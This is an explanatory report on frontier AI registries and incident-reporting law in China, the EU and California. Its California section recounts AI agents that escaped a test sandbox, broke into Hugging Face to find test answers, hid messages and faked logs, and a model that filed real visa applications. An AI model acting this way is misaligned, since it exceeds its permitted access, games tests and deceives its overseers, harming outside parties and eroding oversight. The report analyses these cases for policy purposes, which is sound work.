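# Mandatory registries for frontier AI models and incidents: what is filed, who may rely on it, and what an unfiled warning does

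## What a registry is and what a filing can do in law

China, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois now require companies that train the most capable AI models to report on them. A company typically has to describe a model when it releases it, and to tell a public authority if something later goes badly wrong. Most of these rules took effect in 2025 or later. The models they cover are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models above a legal size threshold. Lawyers have long had to settle, for land, companies and securities, who must act as if they knew a fact once it is on file, and who can complain if it is false. These questions are mostly still open for AI models.

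*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a registry as a centralised database of information about particular products, services, technologies or economic actors. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps several, for food facilities, drugs and medical devices. EU chemicals law requires suppliers to register any substance they manufacture or import above one tonne a year. One modest effect of registration is that anyone with a claim against a company knows where to deliver court papers, because a company that registers has to name an agent to accept them.

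That definition does not cover who may read the database, which matters greatly in law. A registry in the narrower sense relevant to notice and reliance is an official, organised record of filings that the public can read in whole or in part. A filing is a document that a law requires someone to lodge with an authority or enter in a registry.

### Where the report goes

News coverage tends to use "report", "disclose" and "register" as if they meant the same thing. They can describe three quite different arrangements.

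A company may post the document on its own website, where anyone can read it but the company controls the page. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes this approach for reports on model releases and gives no state office the job of collecting them. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

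A company may instead send a confidential report to an authority. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a public-records request. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that anonymises and combines the reports.

The remaining arrangement is entry in a public registry, where an official body holds the document, dates it and lets outsiders search for it. Land and company registers work like this, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. A registry entry is both official and public, unlike a company web page, which is not official, or a confidential report, which is not public. The old rules about who is treated as knowing a fact generally depend on a record that is both, so it is risky to apply them to a system card on a company blog.

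### What the report contains

A capability report is a developer's statement of what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the tests found. Companies and statutes also call it a transparency report, a model report or a system card. The developer publishes it when the model is released. An incident report follows an event and can be very short, stating when the event happened, what happened and why it meets the legal definition. The New York State Senate put transparency and reporting in separate sections of its AI safety act. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also treat them as separate tools in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by California's governor. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome.

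The two kinds of report also fail in different ways. A capability report can be honest at release but out of date a month later because users have found something the testers missed. With incident reports, the more likely failure is that the developer never files one because it decided the event didn't meet the definition of an incident.

Those definitions leave out most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared them and found that the EU's "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke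 it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's wording. The AI Incident Database, an independent collection, accepts near misses, but no law requires anyone to send it anything, so its entries are not filings.

### Who files, and for which models

The reporting duties fall mainly on the developer, the company that trains the model. EU law calls this company the provider, and the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also covers a company that has someone else build the model and then markets it under its own name.

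In this report, a deployer is a business or public body that uses another company's model in its own product or work. EU law splits this group. A hospital that uses a ready-made chatbot is a deployer in the EU sense, while a software firm that builds the chatbot on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider". This report calls both deployers because each depends on a model that another company trained and tested, so they are in much the same position on the question of who knew what. In California's statute, however, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others.

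Legislators decide which models to cover mainly by counting the arithmetic that went into training them. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this sort "often imperfect but necessary". The unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard language model the count is easy to approximate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four to the first two.

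Take a model with 4×10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 2×10^13 training tokens (20 trillion). The product of those two numbers is 8×10^24, and six times that is 4.8×10^25 operations. EU law, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations, and this model is almost five times over. California's definition of a frontier model starts above 10^26, as does New York's, which according to the insurance publisher IRMI takes effect on January 1, 2027. The same model is less than halfway there. So its developer has the EU's heavier duties and, for this model, none under the California or New York act. (The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois statute as very similar to those two in scope.)

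The thresholds also differ in legal effect. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition, so those laws do not cover a model below it. The EU threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent.

The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter handles every token, but overstates compute for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) also accepts an estimate based on hardware, calculated as number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of that speed achieved. With either method, the developer's figure should be accurate to within 30%. In the example, the true figure could then be between about 3.4×10^25 and 6.2×10^25, which is still above the EU line, but a developer with an estimate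 of 1.1×10^25 could be on either side of it.

The total also depends on which operations count. California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so the example model would cross 10^26 if its developer used another 5.2×10^25 operations to improve it. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discarded, but excludes safety testing.

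This is hard for outsiders to check. The research group Epoch AI estimates the training computation of published models. It puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a close match for the example, at 3.8×10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26, which is above both thresholds. But when developers withhold the details, Epoch sometimes has to infer the figure from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known values, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9×10^24 operations, the method gave 1.5×10^25, wrongly putting the model above the EU's threshold. Someone who suspects that a developer should have filed and did not may have no better evidence than an estimate like this.

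A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Its central projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high) and over 200 by 2030. The Commission can change the EU's threshold. In California, a state department must recommend changes each year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

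A deployer can, in theory, become a provider by accident. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes this has happened when a business modifies a model using more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, that threshold is 1.6×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning all of its parameters on a billion tokens of company documents would take about 2.4×10^21 operations, several thousand times less, so ordinary customisation falls far below the threshold.

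### What a filing can do

A filing at least satisfies a legal duty. A California developer that includes the required facts in a system card has complied with the release-report rule, even if nobody reads the card.

A filing can also expose the filer to a penalty. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a business that lost money because it believed the false statement receives none of it.

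The business could recover its loss only if the law entitled it to rely on the filing. To rely on a statement is to act on it in the belief that it is true, and in some fields a person who does so has a remedy against whoever made the statement. A duty to publish does not create that remedy by itself. California's act gives deployers no such claim but leaves remedies under other law intact, so a deployer would have to base its claim on its contract or on the general law on misrepresentation.

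A filing may also serve as evidence. If a developer's report from March describes a hazard, the developer will struggle to argue in June that it did not know about it. A document does not need official status to have this effect, so an internal email can also show what the developer knew. Confidentiality does not necessarily prevent this either, because a court may be able to order someone to produce a report that the public cannot request.

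Finally, a filing can give notice to people who had no part in it, which means the law treats them as knowing its contents.

### Actual and constructive notice

FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines actual notice as "express information of a fact" and constructive notice as notice "imputed by law".

If a mechanic tells a driver that the car's brakes are worn, the driver has actual notice of the problem. A person can have constructive notice of something without being told about it. Suppose a couple buy a house without checking the land records, where a neighbour's right to drive across the garden has been on file for ten years. Although nobody told them about the right, the law treats them as knowing about it because it was on a public register.

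Registers are the classic source of constructive notice but not the only one. Under the next section of the code, also in FindLaw's edition, a person who knows enough that a sensible person would ask questions has constructive notice of whatever those questions would have revealed. The Supreme Court of California applied the distinction between actual and constructive knowledge to Safeco, a company that had to mail notices to the partners in a property business if it actually knew their addresses. Safeco had only their names, from signatures on the loan documents. It could perhaps have traced the addresses, but the court held that this was only constructive knowledge. Because the statute required actual knowledge, Safeco had done enough.

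California's commercial law defines notice differently. Under Justia's *CA Com Code § 1202* (2019), a person has notice of a fact if they actually know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from everything else they know. The second test could matter a good deal to a company with an unread safety warning in a shared inbox.

None of this settles a deployer's legal position when a developer discloses a hazard on a web page or reports it in confidence to a state office. California's act has no provision that treats everyone as having read a developer's website. The answer has to come from comparing old and new regimes on four questions. Who must file, and what must they file? Who may rely on the filing? How do errors come to light, and who corrects them? Does a warning that never reached the register still count against a person who knew of it?

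## Model registers in China and the proposals for national registries

China has required companies to register algorithms since March 2022, when the rules translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) took effect. In August 2023, interim measures on generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) added a second scheme. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs both schemes and publishes lists of what it has accepted.

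China's filing requirements do not depend on a model's size. The 2022 rules require a filing for algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the 2023 measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that trains a model and uses it only in-house does not have to file under the 2023 measures, however large the model is, but a small homework chatbot in a public app store probably has to be registered.

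### From application to entry

The Guangzhou industry bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents required for an algorithm filing: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its safety responsibilities, its own assessment of the algorithm's safety, and the text it proposes to make public. The company has ten working days after launch to submit its details through an online portal. For synthetic media, as Han Kun Law (2023) noted, both the company that offers the service and the one that supplies its technology must file. Officials check that the papers are complete and, if they are, have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry.

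The process for generative AI services is closer to licensing, and the company must complete it before launch. It applies to the regulator's provincial office, which forwards the file to the national office. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a practice guide for businesses, the file normally covers the model's origin, training data and capabilities, and how the company controls risks and content. The model may also have to pass a test. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, mentions a draft Chinese security standard from 2024 under which a model must answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly".

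Correctness is presumably partly political, since the measures require providers to respect "core socialist values" and exclude prohibited content. McKernon and colleagues concluded that the Chinese register exists mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion. An entry is therefore weak evidence about the dangers that concern Californian or European legislators, such as help with building weapons. Getting an entry does take some effort, however. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, and officials there put the average filing time at two months after a drive to shorten it.

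A business that builds a public product on another company's filed model follows a shorter procedure and registers the product with the local office. This registration is called *dengji*, while the filing for the model service is called *bei'an*. Many businesses assume that the model company's filing covers them. Mondaq describes one that connected its product to a filed model through an API and launched without registering. Local inspectors decided that the product needed its own entry and made the company correct the omission.

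A business that substantially retrains a model may have to take the longer route and make a separate filing for the new version. Writing prompts or connecting a library of company documents normally doesn't require this. China has no equivalent of the EU's test of one third of the original training computation. Mondaq advises businesses to consider whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed materially and who now controls it. These criteria leave local officials considerable discretion.

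### The public list and its growth

China's first public list of generative AI services, from April 2024, gave each model's name, the company that filed it, its region and a filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. A live product must also display the name and number of the model it uses, either prominently or on its details page, so a customer can find out which company's model a chatbot uses. The list does not include the model's test results or its flaws.

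China's register of generative AI services has still grown quickly. The figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq for April 2026, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) for August, and the Cyberspace Administration's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

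| End of month | Model services filed nationally | Products registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025 companies filed 446 model services and registered 330 products. In the first ten months of 2026 they registered more products than they filed services, 520 compared with 497. ABC Color cautions that these totals don't count individual models or companies. The Chinese lists increasingly record deployers as well as developers, while the American and European reporting rules for frontier models mostly leave deployers out.

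Register entries go out of date. The 2022 rules give a company ten working days to report a change and twenty to cancel its entry after closing the service. But in *China's AI Landscape*, Qian reviewed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found that the system tracks families of models and mostly misses new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single "DeepSeek" entry. Only a few developers had refiled after an update, even in the scheme the regulator intended for tracking updates.

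For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration reported one changed entry in a register that already held over 1,100. More than one of those services very likely changed in a way that mattered. A deployer who looks up a filing number learns that the regulator once accepted some version of the model, which may not be the version its customers now use.

### Whether filing is an endorsement

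People do read the list as a seal of approval. In July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven phone-based AI services, including Apple's and Samsung's. The technology site Yesky told readers in *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* that the filings verified the services' technical safety and that users could therefore feel more at ease.

The Cyberspace Administration's notice of November 2026 contains no disclaimer against that reading, but on December 6 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security wrote that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reported the statement along with the results of a year of police inspections of listed models and services. Although all the inspected companies had got through the filing process, more than 60% had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, and over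 200 services lacked the required cybersecurity grading. Inspectors may have picked companies they already had doubts about, so the share may not hold for the whole register.

The bureau also warned that if a company cannot show it carried out its safety policy, the policy itself may become evidence of mismanagement. This is probably a risk for companies that copy a template policy into their application to get a number.

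Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal status of a filing. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues for treating an algorithm filing as a "factual" administrative act, roughly a record that the state keeps without granting permission or altering anyone's rights. He also criticises the lack of a proper mechanism for publishing the contents. If he is right, a business that chose a model because it was on the list has little to rely on. The security bureau also considers a company that offers a filed model to the public to be a provider itself, with its own duties to register and assess safety.

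In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign that included failure to file among its first targets, and by July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents for violations of all kinds. The Hong Kong news agency ET Net's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reported that Huawei had added a check of AI filings to its app store's review process. A product without a filing number can therefore lose access to customers before any official acts against it.

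### The American proposals

The main American proposal also depends on such gatekeepers. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments ban deploying an unregistered large model or buying its services. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been a justice of California's Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They set the threshold slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. A developer that gave a deceptive description would at least lose its registration, and with it the right to sell.

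McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among them, turned the idea into a detailed design in 2024. They proposed that a developer should register a model before public release if the model met any of these tests:

- at least 10^26 operations of training computation
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- at least 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a dangerous field or the model demonstrably makes harm in that field easier (the fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication)

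The 400-billion-parameter example model from the previous section does not meet any of the first three tests. It would still have to register if an evaluation showed that it made cyberattacks easier, because its training used far more than 10^23 operations. The token test also covers some models that a computation threshold alone would miss. A compact model with 10^11 parameters and 10^14 training tokens takes about 6×10^25 operations to train, which is below the main threshold, but it would have to register because of how much data it was trained on.

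McKernon and colleagues would allow one entry per model family, an idea borrowed from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register one drug in several strengths as a single entry. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the best earlier version by about 20% in size, computation, data or a dangerous capability. Developers would also review every entry twice a year. This review is needed because a developer that improved its model in steps of 15% would never cross the 20% threshold, even though five such steps would double the starting figure. On paper, this is a large improvement over the Chinese practice that Qian found, but it depends on developers making the updates.

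The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose compares less well with other registries on timing and testing. US law requires registration of a new drug before clinical trials start and of a pesticide before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues would register AI models at public release, arguing that earlier filings would be less reliable and would cover many models that are never released. They accept that a model could do harm before then, by leaking or by escaping control during testing. They considered the science of evaluation too immature to require particular tests, so developers would report only the results of tests they ran anyway. An entry would therefore show only that the developer had filled in the form, whereas a drug's approval rests on trials that the regulator has examined.

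In an article forthcoming in *PNAS*, Hadfield gives a clearer reason for the threshold. It marks where the government's knowledge ends, which is not necessarily where danger begins. She also proposes that commercial customers enforce the scheme. They would face penalties for failing to verify a model's registration, much as employers do for failing to check that a new employee may legally work. Software might check automatically, possibly at every request sent to the model. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could then suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the models.

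This would work well for models that run on the developer's own servers, but much less well for models whose weights anyone can download, since suspending a registration does not delete the copies. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs such a model internally should have to check the register, and notes that open models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That can no longer be assumed, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is free to download and Epoch AI estimates that it is well above the EU's threshold.

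### The fields of a capability filing

The table draws mostly on the fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend. They want the figures for computation and parameters to be accurate within 10% and the amount of data within 5%. The European Commission is less strict and allows a 30% error for computation. The dated history in the last row is not on their list, but a court would need it to establish what a deployer could have read on a given day.

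| Field | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Developer's legal name, address and emergency contact | Report a fault to the right people, or deliver court papers |
| Model family, version and unique number | Check that the model inside a product is the one on file |
| Status: on the market, suspended or withdrawn | Stop using a model that has lost its registration |
| Training computation, parameters and amount of data | Work out which laws apply, and compare models |
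| Types of training data | Spot a model that learned from, say, genetic sequences |
| Outline of the architecture | Interpret the size figures, since some models use only part of their parameters at a time |
| Licence and access to weights | Judge whether the developer could still withdraw or repair the model |
| Intended uses and other uses found in testing | See whether a planned use is one the developer considered |
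| Test methods and results | Repeat a test, or notice that nobody ran the relevant one |
| Known risks and the measures against them | Add safeguards, and later prove what the developer knew |
| Security measures | Assess how easily someone could steal the model |
| Monitoring after release | Find out which faults the developer is watching for |
| Dated history of changes | Establish what the entry stated on a particular day |

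Of these, the version number, test results and known risks would be the most useful to a deployer. The Chinese public list gives each model's name and filing number, but not its test results or known risks.

### Public or confidential

Outsiders can learn quite a lot from a register that lists only basic details. Qian used company names, locations and types of service, without confidential files, to argue that private firms drive Chinese AI development more than the state does and that local governments compete to attract these firms. If a register also included test results, researchers could try to reproduce them, and a deployer could compare two models before signing a contract.

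The American proposals would not allow this. Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is "not democratically legitimate" for AI companies alone to know what they are building, but their registry would share most of that knowledge only with officials. Hadfield defends the choice by comparing the registry to a tax office, which sees a company's accounts without publishing them, and legislators can pass separate laws on public transparency. Confidentiality is reasonable if the aim is to educate the government, but it is awkward for deployers, who would face penalties for using an unregistered model but could see little beyond whether it was registered.

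Trade secrets are the most common reason for confidentiality, and the reason is stronger for some fields in a register than for others. A rival could copy a new architecture or learn from an unusual mix of training data. McKernon and colleagues also observe that developers withhold details about their data because these could expose them to lawsuits and criticism. That is a weaker reason for confidentiality, since a public register is partly meant to reveal such information.

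A public register could also help attackers. Saboteurs could use it to locate data centres, and others could follow a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards. Keeping the records confidential reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they can still be stolen. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, and advise against collecting detailed hardware information at all.

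The last objection is specific to the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The attorney general was to publish the reports. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state positions on controversial subjects. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part.

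American courts are more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. Much of a capability filing should fit that description, including the number of parameters and scores on named tests. A developer's estimate of the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe looks more like an opinion on a contested subject. Some of the suggested fields fall in between. For example, McKernon and colleagues would have developers describe any misalignment between a model's behaviour and its intended goals. A developer could argue that "misalignment" is a disputed concept and that the state is forcing it to take a side.

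### Would a tiered register answer the objections?

A tiered register publishes some fields and keeps the rest confidential. McKernon and colleagues propose a limited version with a searchable public list of registered models, a unique identifier for each, and a certificate or logo that developers could display. The logo seems a mistake, because the press in China took a mere filing number as a sign of safety.

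Tiered disclosure protects trade secrets reasonably well, and regulators have long used it. The Food and Drug Administration publishes a drug's approval status and basic facts about it but protects proprietary trial data. Under EU chemicals law, the public can see a substance's hazard classification and labelling but not its full composition or how the company makes it. An AI register could similarly publish a model's version, status, licence, intended uses and test scores, and keep its architecture and data mix confidential. If a developer considers the exact amount of training computation secret, the register could still publish which legal thresholds the model exceeds.

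Security is a harder problem because a warning about a language model can be nearly the same as instructions for misusing it. A label reading "highly flammable", by contrast, warns a chemical's users without helping anyone make it. Suppose testers find that a model drops its safeguards when a user splits a forbidden request across several messages. Publishing that finding could help deployers add a filter, but it could also help attackers get past the safeguards. The register could publish a vaguer statement, such as that safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, and give the details only to officials. Some deployers could act on that statement, but others would need the details.

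One answer is a middle tier of access for deployers who promise confidentiality. The EU's AI Act does something similar outside any register. McKernon and colleagues note that it requires model providers to give downstream providers details such as architecture and number of parameters. But an attacker can pose as a customer, so information shared with a middle tier of thousands of members would soon leak.

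Tiers do little to address compelled speech, because a developer must still write down its opinion even if only an official reads it, though a court might be more willing to uphold a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator than a requirement to publish. Drafting the form's fields carefully would help more. Requiring developers to report which tests they ran and the results is easier to defend than requiring them to say how dangerous they think their models are.

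The choice of tier also limits the register's legal effect. A court could hardly treat a deployer as knowing what was in a confidential tier, because there would be no public record to support constructive notice. A deployer with access to a middle tier might have actual notice of what it read there, or reason to know what it left unopened, depending on the facts of the case. If the public tier holds only names and numbers, as it does in China, it contains no information about hazards that the law could treat anyone as knowing.

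## California and the OpenAI breach that did not have to be reported

California has no register of frontier models, only the web pages and confidential reports required by its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). In July 2026, the act's seventh month in force, the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

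### The duties in SB 53

The act's duties depend on the size of both the company and the model. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics set by the California Legislature, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it guards unreleased model weights, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The company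 writes most of the rules in its framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give a web address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. These reports contain more than the Chinese public list, although no provision requires a developer to run a particular test.

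Developers send the state two kinds of document in confidence. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

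An incident report must contain four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the model's name. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public-records requests and the annual summary is anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out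 when the act was about to take effect.

The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers confidential reports as well as published documents. (Securities law is a better guide to whether a private party could sue over a false filing.) The civil penalty applies to missing reports as well as false statements, and it depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Only large developers face the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report within 15 days, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

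### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anything and put them in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models and tools, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

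Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help, and announced it on July 16. It counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until some days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200, of which some 700 joined the attack. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9, during the incident. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

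OpenAI disclosed all this publicly and notified EU authorities. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report to California.

Other cases soon came to light. In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded a public library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. Reuters also tied them to the hijacking of a German website in the same month. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had got into other organisations' computers without permission. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

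### Four categories and one possible match

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by four categories, and the breach clearly fails three of them.

One category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, if this causes death or bodily injury. No injuries have been reported from the breach, so it appears to fall outside this category. If a foreign spy copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and hurt no one, that theft would fall outside it too.

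Another kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The breach was the right sort of event but much too small to qualify. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and a model evading its developer's control. But a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in Hugging Face's market value would not count towards the $1 billion, because the act excludes lost equity.

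The loss-of-control category describes what happened at OpenAI fairly well, except that it, too, requires death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception of the developer, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Fake log entries and hidden messages look like deceptive techniques against a developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It appears only in this category and applies only to tests meant to bring out "this behavior", which is deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. The company could reply that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a realistic hacking test encourages concealment. But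 telling a model to attack a practice target is quite different from telling it to falsify the company's own records.

The requirement of increased risk is harder to apply. Many people would consider it good evidence of increased catastrophic risk that hundreds of agents coordinated in secret and attacked an outside company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to get test answers, that the damage was limited and that its risk assessments already accounted for such skills. Because the act does not define "materially increased", Cal OES's conclusion is defensible but not required by the text.

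In practice, the developer makes this judgement first and alone. If it gets the judgement wrong, the act's good-faith exception offers no defence, because it protects statements and does not mention missing reports. But a company that reads the category as narrowly as Cal OES did faces little risk of action by the state.

The quarterly summaries could also have brought the breach to the state's attention, because they deal with internal use. But LawAI found that the duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

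Legislators probably did not want this result. A 2025 analysis for the California Assembly described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", a phrase that suggests a broader scope than deaths and billion-dollar losses. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his stricter earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

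### Reporting near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, which SB 53 mostly does not. The Hugging Face breach is hard to classify because it was an actual intrusion with a victim, and is a near miss only when measured against SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

A purer example came from Anthropic in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. Nobody was harmed,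 but a model that uses a live page when the practice one breaks could do a lot of damage if the page belonged to a bank.

LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, made near misses part of a set of seven amendments to SB 53. Its first priority is to replace most of the harm tests with events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report each of these when it happens, whether or not harm follows:

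- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or theft or alteration of them
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Under LawAI's proposal, the breach would qualify as both a circumvention and a cyberattack, and OpenAI would not have to decide how much it had raised the risk of catastrophe. LawAI would also lower the threshold for actual harm from 50 casualties to one death, one serious injury or substantial property damage, if a model materially contributed to the harm in one of the catastrophic-risk fields. A broader clause would cover anything outside the list, including near misses, that the developer believes bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Cal OES could add categories by regulation.

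Because the 15 days start only on discovery, these rules would reward a company for not looking for incidents. LawAI therefore wants companies to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in August 2026. The company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins, and to tighten security throughout development.

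Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established firms, because newcomers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. The objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting, since filing a report costs little once a company knows what happened. But the two are hard to separate, because a developer that monitors nothing will know of few near misses to report. California could limit the burden by applying the monitoring duty only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold that SB 53 already uses.

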